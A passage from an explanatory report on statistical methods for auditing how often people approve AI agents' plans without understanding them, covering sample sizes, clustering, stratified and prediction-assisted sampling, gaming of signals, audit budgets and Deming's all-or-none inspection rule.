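Suppose that auditors can reuse 16 of the 20 hours for other approvals by the same person, and the other four are specific to each approval. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives three approvals per person. These take 28 hours and are worth about 1.9 independent audits, or 15 hours per independent audit instead of 20. If the auditors can reuse only ten of the 20 hours, examining two approvals per person takes 19.5 hours per independent audit, and saving half an hour is hardly worthwhile. The auditors should cover all of a person's selected approvals in one meeting, so that the approver cannot study between audits.

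In Rwanda, the cheapest plan depended on travel costs. Assuming $500 to reach each worker, $10 for each household and a correlation of 0.1, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues calculated that checking 15 households for each of three workers would cost $1,950, compared with $10,200 for checking one household for each of 20 workers. But plans with few workers lose more accuracy if the true correlation is higher than expected. In simulations where the correlation was 0.2 instead of 0.1, a plan with four workers passed bad areas 13.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a plan with nine.

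### Methods from disease surveys

Vets face both clustering and imperfect tests when they try to show that a region is free of a disease. Infection often spreads through a herd, so a few herds may have many infected animals while the rest have none. "Free" means that the disease is rarer than a chosen threshold. Stevenson and Sergeant explain in *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR* that only a perfect test of every animal could show that there is no disease at all.

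The surveys use one threshold for the share of herds infected and another for the share of animals infected within an infected herd. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculated that officials would have to test nine animals in each of 62 herds to detect the virus if it had infected at least 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in each infected herd. If at least 30% of herds were infected, testing nine herds would be enough.

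Kopacka's *FFD* describes software that treats the examination of a herd as a single test with its own sensitivity. Testing more animals raises that sensitivity, so the survey needs fewer herds. In one example, vets have to show that no more than 0.2% of 15,000 herds are infected, using a test that detects 90% of infected animals. If they accept a 70% chance of detecting an infected herd, they need to test at most seven animals per herd, but in 2,036 herds.

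The same calculation works for approvers. Suppose two of the organisation's 20 approvers rubber-stamp half of their plans and the rest none, and the organisation wants a 95% chance of detecting this. With a sensitivity of 0.8, each audit of either person detects rubber-stamping with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Three audits of one of them all find nothing with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If auditors examine everybody three times, they miss both people with probability 0.22², which is just under 5%. The table gives the number of audits needed if they examine fewer people.

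| Approvers examined | Audits of each | Total audits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 |
| 18 | 4 | 72 |
| 17 | 5 | 85 |
| 16 | 6 | 96 |
| 15 | no number is enough | – |

With 15 approvers, the random choice leaves out both people 5.3% of the time, so the organisation cannot reach 95% no matter how thorough the audits are.

This method assumes that every failure is genuine, so the organisation should confirm failures with a second audit, as before, and use the combined sensitivity of the two audits.

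### The group's rate and verdicts on individuals

The rubber-stamping rate is the share of approvals that are rubber-stamped, which can differ greatly from the share of people who rubber-stamp. If 2 of 20 approvers each give 200 of the 1,000 approvals and rubber-stamp them all, the rubber-stamping rate is at least 40%, even though those two people are only 10% of the approvers.

Bodkin and colleagues' data on code review contain a similar difference. Pull requests with detectable AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive a formal review. The gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors produced it.

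To estimate the share of people who rubber-stamp, the organisation must first decide how often someone has to do it to count. If the cut-off is half of their plans, five audits of a person at that level will include at least one failure about 97% of the time. Auditing all 20 approvers this way takes 100 audits. However, one failure would not show that someone meets the cut-off, because a person who rubber-stamps only 5% of plans would fail at least one of five audits 23% of the time.

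Showing that one person's long-run rate is below 5% takes 59 clean audits, the same as for the whole group, because the zero-failure formula includes the rate and the number of audits but not the number of people. The number falls a little if the claim covers only a limited set of approvals. One person's 200 approvals in a year require 51 clean audits, or 1,020 hours, and the 1,000 approvals that all 20 people give in a quarter require 57.

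An organisation that audits many people will find some who look bad by chance. This weakens the case for condemning someone after only a few audits, which seems reasonable because a person who rubber-stamps everything will fail every perfect audit. Suppose that 20 approvers each approve plans they don't understand 5% of the time, and auditors examine three approvals by each. The chance that at least one approver fails two or more audits is about 14%. If auditors are 94.7% accurate, as in the earlier example, the chance rises to 42%.

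The auditors may also misjudge the same person repeatedly. Someone with a poor memory may keep failing despite having understood every plan, and someone who talks well may keep passing without having understood any. More audits of either person would then make the organisation more confident in the wrong verdict. Sixty audits spread over the group can support a conclusion about how often its members approve plans they do not understand, but three per person are too few for decisions about anyone's job.

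### Plan types, teams and sessions

Approvals by different people can also be alike because they are for the same type of plan. Suppose that 10% of each person's approvals are for database migrations and that nobody in the organisation understands these plans. Auditing one approval from each of the 20 approvers would miss the problem about 12% of the time, when none of the 20 selected plans is a migration. Auditing more people would help only because it would add more plans to the sample.

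Approvals can be clustered by team as well as by person. Killip and colleagues note that doctors who choose to work together share similarities, just as one doctor's patients do. Approvers in one team may have the same deadlines and copy each other's habits, so ten people from one team may reveal little about another. Fatigue may also make approvals given late in a long session similar, and a strict auditor who examines a whole team can make its members look alike.

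A single average correlation can hide these causes. Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Sample size estimation to substantiate freedom from disease for clustered binary data*, analysed salmonella on pig carcasses in two Greek slaughterhouses. Contamination varied greatly from day to day, but the unexplained variation almost vanished once they accounted for whether two of the workers on the line had carried salmonella that day. They recommend calculating separate sample sizes for groups with clearly different patterns. Likewise, if an organisation finds that its failures come mostly from database plans, it can treat those plans as a separate population, and the remaining approvals may then be close to independent.

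## Choosing which approvals to audit

Every bound so far assumes that the organisation draws its sample at random from a complete list of approvals and audits everything it draws. If it doesn't, the formulas may give a badly wrong estimate. Once it samples this way, the organisation can learn more from each audit by using signals that are easy to collect, such as a short quiz after every approval.

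### A complete list and a random draw

The PCAOB suggests that auditors look for debts missing from a company's accounts by sampling later payments and checking whether the company had recorded what it owed. An organisation can test its approval log the same way, starting from the plans its agents carried out and looking in the log for each plan's approval. Software can often do this matching for every plan.

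Unlogged approvals matter because they are unlikely to be typical. Suppose the log holds 1,000 approvals, of which 3% are rubber stamps, and people gave another 100 by chat message, of which 40% are rubber stamps. The true rate is then 70 in 1,100, or 6.4%, more than twice the rate in the log.

The organisation also has to decide what counts as one approval. If someone approves a plan, asks for a change and then approves the revision, the log may hold two entries. The organisation can count these as one approval or two, as long as it decides before drawing the sample.

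To draw the sample, the organisation can freeze the log, number the entries and select from them with a random number generator. Someone should set the generator's starting value in front of a witness, for example by rolling dice, so that nobody can repeat the draw until it gives a convenient sample. For some tests, PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, where the auditor picks items without any system. That method can't support an upper bound, because each item's chance of selection is unknown.

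Taking every 25th approval from a random starting point is also acceptable. If the log is sorted by approver, this yields exactly two approvals from each of the 20 people. If it is sorted by time, anyone who learns which approvals were picked first can work out which will be picked next.

Auditors can also select approvals throughout the quarter, while memories are fresh, but this is a little more complicated. If they draw three approvals from a week with 40 and three from a week with 120, each approval in the quiet week is three times as likely to be chosen, so its verdict should count a third as much. Auditors could instead select each new approval with a probability of 4%. Every approval would then have the same chance of selection, but the number of audits would vary, usually between 28 and 52. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, call this variation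 a fundamental flaw, because budgets are fixed and a varying sample size can make the estimate less precise. Their method fixes the number of audits without changing each approval's chance of selection, but it needs the whole list in advance.

### Audits that cannot take place

Some approvers will be ill, on leave or working elsewhere by the time the auditor calls. The PCAOB tells auditors who cannot examine a selected item, even by other suitable means, to consider why and ordinarily to count it as a deviation. Suppose an organisation selects 60 approvals, and 56 pass their audits but the other four cannot be audited. Counting those four as deviations changes the result from 0 in 56 to 4 in 60, or about 7%.

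| Treatment of the four missing audits | Failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| Leave them out | 0 of 56 | 5.2% |
| Count them as failures | 4 of 60 | 14.6% |

Only the last bound holds regardless of what the four approvers would have said. If people who expect to fail avoid auditors, the estimate will be too low whether the auditor leaves out the missing cases or draws replacements for them. For example, if 10% of approvals come from people who avoid auditors, and 30% of those approvals are rubber stamps compared with 2% of the rest, the true rate is 4.8%, but an auditor who keeps drawing replacements will estimate 2%.

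One missing audit out of 60 raises the cautious bound from 4.9% to 7.7%, so an hour spent rescheduling a meeting is far more useful than an hour on an extra audit. The organisation should write down its rule for missed meetings before the draw, such as allowing one rescheduled meeting within a week and then counting the audit as a failure, and should publish the result with missing audits counted both ways. If it knows that some approvers have left, it can remove their approvals from the list before the draw, but its conclusion then covers only the approvals that remain.

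In tests of account balances, PCAOB does not require an auditor to track down missing items if counting them all as errors would leave the conclusion unchanged. Under the same rule, a group that is allowed two failures in 124 audits passes if one audit is missing and the others found no failures, because counting the missing audit as a failure gives only one.

### Why auditors cannot skip approvals that look sound

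Auditors would rather spend 20 hours on a suspicious approval than on one whose record shows careful notes and sensible questions. Bodkin and colleagues let them choose work that is important, new or poorly reviewed, and drop a case after reading the records.

This freedom would invalidate an upper bound. Suppose auditors draw 60 approvals at random, accept 40 that look sound without auditing them, and audit the other 20, which all pass. If they report 60 passes, they will claim a bound of 4.9%, even though they have audited none of the approvals that look sound, which make up about two-thirds of all approvals. That bound is justified only if they can reliably recognise understanding from paperwork, in which case deep audits would be unnecessary.

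Bodkin and colleagues therefore require auditors to carry out every randomly selected audit, and want them to report the results separately from those of audits chosen because of risk. If three of ten suspicious approvals and one of 30 random ones fail, the pooled failure rate is 10%. But only the random audits represent all approvals, and they give an estimate of 3.3%, with an upper bound of about 15%.

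Audits chosen for risk are still better than random audits at finding approvals given without understanding. If 30% of suspicious approvals are of this kind, ten audits of them will catch at least one about 97% of the time. If the overall rate is 7.6%, ten random audits will catch at least one about 55% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues note that risk cues become important for early detection when failures are rare.

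An organisation can also combine the two methods without biasing the estimate. The PCAOB lets auditors examine every item that is too important to leave to sampling, then sample from the rest. An organisation could adopt a written rule to audit the ten plans with the greatest potential for damage and sample from the other 990. It would then add the number of rubber stamps it found among the ten to its estimate of the number among the 990.

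### Dividing the audits between two groups

Auditors can use a signal that is easy to collect to guide which approvals they sample, while still giving every approval a known chance of selection. Suppose approvers in the running example take a two-minute quiz after each approval. The quiz flags 200 of the 1,000 approvals. Of these, 30% are rubber stamps, compared with 2% of the other 800. That makes 60 + 16 = 76 rubber stamps, a rate of 7.6%.

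In stratified sampling, the auditor draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum, and weights the results by the size of the group. Suppose the organisation audits 27 flagged approvals, of which eight fail, and 33 unflagged ones, of which one fails. The estimate is

0.2 × 8/27 + 0.8 × 1/33 = 8.4%.

Dividing the nine failures by the 60 audits would give 15%, which is far too high because the sample overrepresents flagged approvals.

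The split of 27 to 33 comes from a rule that Skalnes and Oberst trace to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. The number of audits in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a rate p. That product is 200 × 0.458, or 92, for the flagged group and 800 × 0.14, or 112, for the others. The flagged group should therefore get 45% of the audits, although it contains 20% of the approvals.

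At the assumed rates, this design has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 102 audits to match it, so using the quiz saves roughly 40 audits, or 800 hours. Part of the saving comes from sampling the groups separately. If the 60 audits were split in proportion to group size, 12 to 48, they would be as precise as 73 chosen at random. The rest comes from auditing a larger share of the group whose verdicts are less predictable.

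If audits take longer in one group than in the other, the organisation should divide each group's figure by the square root of the hours an audit takes. Suppose flagged approvals involve longer plans and take 30 hours each to audit, while the others take 15. A total of 1,200 hours then allows 21 flagged and 38 unflagged audits, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Keeping the old ratio for the same total hours would increase the standard error by only about 0.04 points, so rough estimates of audit time are enough.

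A quiz that doesn't predict misunderstanding is a bigger problem. If both groups had a rate of 7.6%, the 27-to-33 split would give an estimate only as precise as one from 48 random audits, because too few audits would go to the group that contains most of the approvals. Skalnes and Oberst also find that simple random sampling can beat weighted selection when the weights come from a very bad predictor. An organisation trying a signal for the first time should therefore assign fewer audits to the flagged group than the rule suggests.

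### Measuring the signal everywhere and correcting it

If the signal also takes time to measure, the organisation can use double sampling, which means measuring the signal on a large random sample and auditing a smaller sample taken from it. Suppose the quiz and its marking take ten minutes per approval. Giving it to 400 randomly chosen approvals instead of all 1,000 saves 100 hours, enough for five more audits. The 60 audits would then be as informative as about 97 random ones, instead of about 100.

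Prediction-powered inference, which can correct audit verdicts with those of a more thorough panel, can correct a cheap signal with audits in the same way. It does not require groups, only a prediction for every approval, such as a model's estimate of the probability that the approver did not understand the plan. The estimated rate is

the average prediction over all approvals + the average of (verdict − prediction) over the audited ones,

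where a failed audit counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the predictions average 9% over the whole log and 10% over 60 randomly chosen audits, of which five fail. The model expected six failures, so its predictions were too high by 1 in 60, or 1.7 points. The corrected estimate is 7.3%. According to Skalnes and Oberst, survey statisticians had the same idea in the 1970s and called it the difference estimator.

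The correction is essential. Chen and colleagues found that, for some pairs of chatbots, intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts of AI judges never contained the true result in 1,000 random splits of the data.

Taking a yes-or-no signal at face value can also waste audits. If the organisation treated each flag in the quiz example as a prediction of certain failure, it would predict 200 rubber stamps when there are 76. The correction would remove this error on average, but it would vary so much between samples that 60 audits would be only as precise as about 30 random audits without the signal. A tuned version multiplies the signal by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best factor is 0.28, the difference between the two groups' failure rates, and it makes 60 random audits as precise as 73 without the signal. Splitting the audits in proportion to group size gives the same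 gain.

In general, a signal whose correlation with the verdict is r can make each audit as informative as up to 1/(1 − r²) audits without it. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive this as a rule of thumb for planning studies and show that, for estimating an average, no prediction can contribute more. This limit applies to random audits, so using the signal to choose which plans to audit can add more, as it did in the stratified example.

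| Correlation between signal and verdict | Worth of each audit | 60 audits are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 167 |

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach when rubber stamps are rare. The quiz in the example catches 79% of them and wrongly flags 15% of understood approvals, but its correlation with the verdict is 0.42. At a rubber-stamping rate of 5%, a quiz that caught 80% of rubber stamps could flag no more than about 1% of understood approvals if it were to reach 0.8. Even deep audits may not be that accurate. A gain of 1.2 or 1.3 is more realistic.

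Using the signal can also make the estimate worse in small samples. The organisation has to estimate the tuning factor from its own audits, and will do so poorly with a few dozen audits and a handful of failures. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, a correlated signal helps only above a minimum sample size and an uncorrelated one always makes the estimate worse. An organisation could avoid the problem by setting the factor from earlier quarters' data, since any factor chosen without looking at the current verdicts leaves the estimate correct on average.

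None of these methods corrects wrong audit verdicts. The signal helps estimate the share of approvals that would fail an audit, but such errors can still make that share differ from the rubber-stamping rate.

### Giving each approval its own chance

An organisation with a detailed score for every approval can give each one its own probability of selection, then count each failure as 1 divided by that probability. In the stratified example, a flagged approval had a 27/200 chance of selection, so each failure stands for about 7.4 approvals. An unflagged one had a 33/800 chance, so each failure stands for about 24. The eight flagged failures and one unflagged failure add up to an estimated 83.5 rubber stamps in 1,000 approvals, the same 8.4% as before.

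For company accounts, Shekhar and colleagues show that the ideal chance of selecting a transaction is proportional to the amount of money misstated in it. Nobody knows that amount in advance. If no AI system has scored the transactions, the auditor selects them in proportion to their recorded value. If very accurate scores are available, the auditor selects in proportion to the recorded value times the score. In simulations where every score was within 10% of the truth, using the scores to select transactions reduced the number of audits needed.

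Scores for plan approvals cannot be that accurate, because an understood approval has a verdict of 0, and any positive score for it is infinitely too high in relative terms. Shekhar and colleagues have a second method for scores of unknown quality. It keeps the selection unchanged and uses the score to adjust each result, with the score's weight based on past audits. In their simulations, a strongly correlated score saved many audits, while a poor one came to receive little weight.

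Later work called "active inference" selects more cases where a model is unsure and uses the results to correct the model's predictions. For estimating a rate, the most informative approvals to audit are those with about an even chance of failing. Auditing an approval with a 90% chance of failing is no more informative than auditing one with a 10% chance, because the auditor can predict both verdicts equally well.

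This approach works poorly when the model is overconfident. If the model is nearly certain that an approval was understood, that approval will rarely be selected. If it is selected and the audit finds it was not understood, dividing by the tiny selection probability gives it an enormous weight. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use survey data on approval of a presidential candidate to show that active selection can give less precise estimates than random selection when the model is trained on few examples. They mix the two methods, selecting more at random when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. With enough data to judge the scores, the mixture does no worse than either method alone. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same problem by learning the selection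 rule from the data.

Estimates can be unreliable when failures are rare, even if the audit mixes guided and uniform selection. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They used labels for 2.5% of the transactions and computed intervals that should have contained the true fraud rate 95% of the time. The intervals did so 92% of the time when selection was uniform, but only 63% to 82% of the time when a model guided half of the selection and the rest was uniform. The model had put the chance of fraud below 1% for 39 of the fraudulent transactions. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples which missed these cases produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

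An organisation that audits plan approvals has a few dozen verdicts instead of 3,500, though its failures are more common. Dividing the approvals into two or three groups, with a fixed number of audits in each, is probably as refined a design as it can use. This design is also easier to explain to someone who doubts the result.

### The unflagged approvals limit the bound

A signal that improves the estimate may not lower the upper bound. Suppose all 60 audits in the stratified design pass. With 33 clean audits of unflagged approvals, the rubber-stamp rate in that group could still be as high as 8.7%, at 95% confidence. Since the group makes up 80% of the log, its rubber stamps could be about 7% of all approvals. Auditing all 200 flagged approvals would not lower this figure, even if they all passed.

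A simple random sample of 60 audits, all clean, would have given a bound of 4.9%. The design that best estimates the rate is therefore worse than simple random sampling for showing that the rate is low. The next table compares three ways of dividing 60 audits.

| Flagged and unflagged audits | Random audits they are worth, if the quiz works as assumed | Random audits they are worth, if the quiz is useless | Upper bound if all 60 pass |
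|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 48 | 73 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 and 40 | 96 | 56 | 5.8% |
| 27 and 33 | 102 | 48 | 6.9% |

The split in the middle row keeps most of the quiz's benefit while loosening the bound much less, and it loses little if the quiz turns out to be useless. An organisation that wants both an estimate and a bound should choose a similar split. If it only wants to show that its rate is below 5%, it should split the audits in proportion to group size, and it will need 59 clean audits, the same number as without a quiz.

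The organisation cannot avoid this problem by assuming that people nearly always understand the plans in unflagged approvals. If it knew that people failed to understand at most 2% of those plans, unflagged approvals could add no more than 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate, and it could use nearly all its audits on the flagged group. But establishing that 2% limit at 95% confidence would take 149 audits of unflagged approvals, all finding that the approver understood the plan.

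### When approvers learn which signals count

Approvers will eventually find out what the organisation measures. If it measures reading time, they can leave the plan open while they answer email. If it uses a quiz, they can share the answers or paste the plan into a chatbot. They have a motive to do this, because a flagged approval in the example is more than three times as likely to be audited as an unflagged one.

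Suppose 40 of the 60 rubber stamps the quiz used to flag now pass it, and nothing else changes. The quiz now flags 160 approvals instead of 200, which management may mistake for an improvement. If management estimates the overall rate from last quarter's figures (30% of flagged approvals and 2% of the rest were rubber stamps), it will get 6.5%, although the true rate is still 7.6%.

Fresh random audits in both groups would protect the organisation from this mistake. Their estimate stays correct on average however much people game the quiz, because it depends on this quarter's verdicts and not on how well flags identified rubber stamps in the past. But gaming makes the estimate less precise. The unflagged group now contains 56 rubber stamps in 840 approvals (6.7%), and 60 audits split 27 to 33 between the groups give only as much precision as 49 audits drawn at random from all approvals.

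The organisation may not notice the change quickly. Three or more failures among 33 unflagged audits would be a strong warning, because this would happen only about 3% of the time at the old failure rate of 2%. But even at the new rate, it would happen only 38% of the time. Comparing flags with verdicts over several quarters would give a better chance of spotting the change.

Bodkin and colleagues list five kinds of signal that an AI laboratory could collect, mostly from its records of how staff work with agents: how concretely people specify the work, how deeply they question the agent, how often and how long they inspect its output, how well they document it, and how they review code. Some of these are harder to fake than others. A specific question about what happens if a migration stops halfway is better evidence of understanding than ten minutes with the plan open, although an approver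 could ask an AI system to write the question. Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures do not prove good comprehension and that changes do not prove bad comprehension. Most of the measures are untried, and they propose checking them against audit results.

Keeping the signals secret might delay gaming, but people will notice a quiz. Removing the reward for gaming is probably more effective. If a flag affects only the chance of an audit, and a failed audit has no consequences for the approver, there is little to gain from avoiding one. Once managers rank people by quiz score or reading time, approvers will work on the score, whether or not they understand the plans. The organisation should also give approvals with perfect signals a substantial chance of selection. With 33 audits among 800 unflagged approvals, someone who gives 50 approvals and never triggers a flag still has about an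 88% chance of at least one audit in the quarter.

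## What a fixed budget of audit hours can show

Most organisations will do as many audits as they have hours for, so the length of an audit largely determines what they can learn. The running example uses an invented figure of 20 hours per audit. A plan for a pilot at a leading AI laboratory implies more than 40.

### What the proposed pilot would cost

Bodkin and colleagues expect 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each. Two external auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the laboratory works and then carry out two audits a week together, so the pilot would last around three months. The laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours on it, including 132 in the ninety-minute meetings, which four staff members would attend each time.

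The meetings take up little of the auditors' time. Two auditors spend a combined three hours in a ninety-minute meeting, so more than 40 of the 45 hours go on preparation, reports and other work. The auditors also need to learn about the laboratory only once. Two weeks of learning by two people takes about 160 hours, so if the 1,000 hours include this, another 22 audits at the same laboratory would take about 840.

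An audit of a single plan should take less time than the pilot, because the auditor has to master only a few pages and question one person, while the pilot covers research that may have taken a team six weeks. Twenty hours seems plausible for a complicated plan, but nobody has tried it.

The pilot's 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the laboratory's work would fail. If all 22 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 12.7%, so about one piece of work in eight could still have no one who understands it. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that failures may be too rare to judge the audits by, and plan to count minor gaps in understanding as well. These should be more common, but 22 audits would still measure their frequency only roughly. If 40% of audits found a minor gap, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

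Missed meetings could weaken the result further. One of the pilot's success criteria is that at least 90% of meetings take place on time. The pilot could meet this target and still miss two of the 22. Cautiously counting those two as failures would raise the upper bound from 12.7% to about 26%.

### How the bound depends on cost

If each audit takes as long as in the pilot, the 59 clean audits needed for an upper bound of 5% would take about 2,700 hours. A bound of 1% needs 299 clean audits, or 13,600 hours, which is about seven people working full time for a year.

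An organisation with a budget of B hours can do B/c audits if each one takes c hours. As the bound after n clean audits is about 3/n, it is also about

3 × c / B.

Halving the hours each audit takes therefore halves the bound, just as doubling the budget would. With 1,000 hours, an organisation gets a bound of 12.7% if each audit takes as long as in the pilot, and 5.8% if each takes 20 hours.

The most obvious way for the pilot to save hours would be to have each auditor work alone. If auditors could prepare as quickly alone as they do together, the same hours would allow 44 audits and lower the bound to 6.6%. But the laboratory would lose the separate grades that show whether two auditors agree, which is one of the main things a pilot should find out. Working alone makes more sense once there is some evidence that the auditors are consistent.

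Shortening the meeting would save little time and could make the audit much worse. In Bodkin and colleagues' fictional case of the team that failed, an auditor who stopped after the opening questions would have saved perhaps an hour out of 45 and passed the team.

### Many short checks or a few deep audits

An organisation could also replace deep audits with much shorter checks. Suppose an auditor reads the plan, telephones the approver and asks ten standard questions, which takes two hours in all. A budget of 900 hours is enough for either 20 deep audits of 45 hours each or 450 of these checks.

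If neither method ever fails someone who understood the plan, the method with the higher sensitivity per hour is better. Suppose the audit catches 90% of rubber stamps and the check only 30%. The audit's sensitivity is 0.9/45, or 0.02 per hour, while the check's is 0.3/2, or 0.15 per hour, more than seven times as high. If 2% of approvals were rubber stamps, the 20 audits would find at least one about 30% of the time, and the 450 checks about 93% of the time. The checks would be better even if they caught only 5% of rubber stamps.

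This advantage depends heavily on there being no false failures. Ten quick questions give an approver little chance to recover from a lapse of memory, so the check might wrongly fail 10% of people who understood the plan, while the audit might wrongly fail 5%. At those rates, 450 checks in a group with no rubber stamps would produce about 45 failures. The organisation can correct for false failures, but the correction magnifies any error in the assumed rates, and the error grows much more when the test is weak.

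| | 20 deep audits | 450 short checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Upper bound if none fail and there are no false failures | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Specificity, allowing for false failures | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate, at a true rate of 2% | 6.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Average estimate if the specificity is really two points lower | 4.3% | 11.8% |

With these error rates, the 450 checks give a slightly less precise estimate than the 20 audits. Misjudging the check's specificity is a worse problem. If the organisation believes it is 0.90 when it is really 0.88, the estimated rate will average about 12% instead of 2% (last row). Doing more checks would not help, because the error comes from the assumed specificity.

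A deep audit of everyone who fails a check would remove most of the false failures, but 45 of these audits, at 45 hours each, would take over 2,000 hours. To stay within 900 hours, the organisation could do only about 138 checks and around 14 follow-up audits. If none of the failures were confirmed, the upper bound would be about 8%, assuming the follow-up audits cleared every false failure and missed no more rubber stamps than other audits do. That is still well below the 15.5% from 20 deep audits.

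### Rubber stamps that a short check never catches

A check with an average sensitivity of 30% can still miss one kind of rubber stamp entirely. Suppose it catches 60% of the people who barely read the plan, but none of those who studied it and misunderstood it, because they can answer all ten standard questions. Its sensitivity is 30% if the two kinds are equally common, but zero if every rubber stamp in the organisation comes from a misunderstanding. In that case all 450 checks would pass, and the organisation would report an upper bound of 2.2% whatever the true rate was.

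Splitting the budget between the two methods gives some protection. The table assumes that there are no false failures and that deep audits catch 90% of both kinds.

| How the organisation spends 900 hours | Chance of a failure if 2% of approvals were barely read | Chance of a failure if 10% were studied but misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deep audits | 30% | 85% |
| 450 short checks | over 99% | 0% |
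| 10 deep audits and 225 short checks | 94% | 61% |

The mixed design has a good chance of detecting either problem, but it gives only a weak upper bound on how often people misunderstand the plans they approve. If all ten deep audits passed, up to 29% of approvals could still involve a misunderstanding. The budget would also cover fewer checks if some produced false failures, because those need follow-ups. With a false-failure rate of 10%, half of the budget would cover about 70 checks and their follow-ups, instead of 225 checks.

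If an organisation mainly fears that people have stopped reading plans, it should probably spend most of its hours on short checks. If it wants to publish a bound on the rubber-stamping rate, it should spend them on deep audits, because a verdict is more trustworthy when the auditor has followed up on the approver's answers. It could also give each person the short check before their deep audit, which would take little time and gradually show which rubber stamps the check misses.

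### When sampling is worth paying for

Auditing takes time that the organisation could use to prevent harm directly, so it is worth doing only if the results could change what the organisation does. Suppose management is considering having a second person read every plan next quarter. A careful reading takes two hours, so reading 1,000 plans would take 2,000 hours.

The benefit depends on how much harm rubber stamps do. As in the earlier example, 2% of proposed plans are bad. Suppose a bad plan takes 2,000 hours to put right, and approvers stop bad plans if they understand them. The expected harm of one rubber stamp is then 2% of 2,000, or 40 hours. At a rubber-stamping rate of 5%, the quarter's 50 rubber stamps cause 2,000 hours of expected harm, which equals the time the second reader spends. The second reader is worthwhile only above that rate, assuming they understand every plan and stop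 all the bad ones.

Now suppose that management believes the rate is either 2%, with a probability of 70%, or 25%, with a probability of 30%.

| | Cost if the rate is 2% | Cost if the rate is 25% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second reader | 800 hours | 10,000 hours | 3,560 hours |
| Second reader for every plan | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| The better choice in each case | 800 hours | 2,000 hours | 1,160 hours |

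Without any audits, management should appoint the second reader, which takes 2,000 hours. If management knew the true rate, the average would fall to 1,160 hours, a saving of 840. Ten audits at 20 hours each are worth doing. If management appoints the second reader only when at least one audit fails, the average is about 1,650 hours including the audits, a saving of 350. Fifty-nine audits would take 1,180 hours, which is more than the 840 hours that knowing the true rate would save.

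More audits are justified if the decision will stand for longer. If it stands for a year, perfect knowledge is worth 3,360 hours. If management does twenty audits at the start and appoints the second reader when two or more fail, the audits would save about 2,500 hours after subtracting the time spent on them.

Audits are much less useful when the harm from a bad plan is very large or very small. If a bad plan would take 40,000 hours to repair, the second reader is worth having even at a rubber-stamping rate of 2%, so knowing whether the rate is 2% or 25% would not change the decision. If a bad plan would take only 50 hours to repair, the second reader would not be worth having even if every approval were a rubber stamp.

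These figures leave out things that are hard to count, such as customers' trust and the effect of audits on how carefully people read. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, warned against relying too much on such calculations. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he guessed that if those manufacturers had used cost-benefit analysis in 1949 to decide whether to adopt statistical quality control, they would have rejected the method or still be studying the question.

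### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming also objected to sampling more directly, arguing that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one. If the share of defective parts is below this ratio, it should inspect none, and if the share is above it, it should inspect them all.

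In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, a ratio of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, but the company tested every one. This wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The error rate of 0.1% was higher than the cost ratio of 0.05%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

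The reasoning is easy to follow in a formula from Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*. If N is the number of items, n the number inspected, c the cost of an inspection, k the loss from a missed defect and p the share of defects, the expected total cost is

N × p × k + n × (c − p × k).

Each inspection costs c and prevents an average loss of p × k. If c is less than p × k, each inspection lowers the total cost, so the manufacturer should inspect everything. If c is greater, each inspection raises the total cost, so the manufacturer should inspect nothing. Inspecting only some items never costs less than the better of these two options.

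For plan approvals, the formula's inspection is the second reading, because it happens before the plan runs and can prevent the harm. With c = 2 hours and k = 40, the dividing line is the 5% found above. A deep audit comes too late to prevent anything, and even if it came in time, auditing 60 of 1,000 approvals would remove only 6% of the rubber stamps on average. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) makes a similar point about a supplier with three defects per million parts. Inspecting 260 parts from a delivery of 1,000 would raise the probability that the rest are all sound only from 99.6% to 99.7%.

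So Deming's objection holds against sampling to remove rubber stamps, but not against sampling to find out how common they are, because applying his rule requires knowing p. Chernoff and Ray prove the all-or-none result for a known p. When p is unknown, they recommend a sequential plan, in which each inspection also helps the inspector decide about the remaining items.

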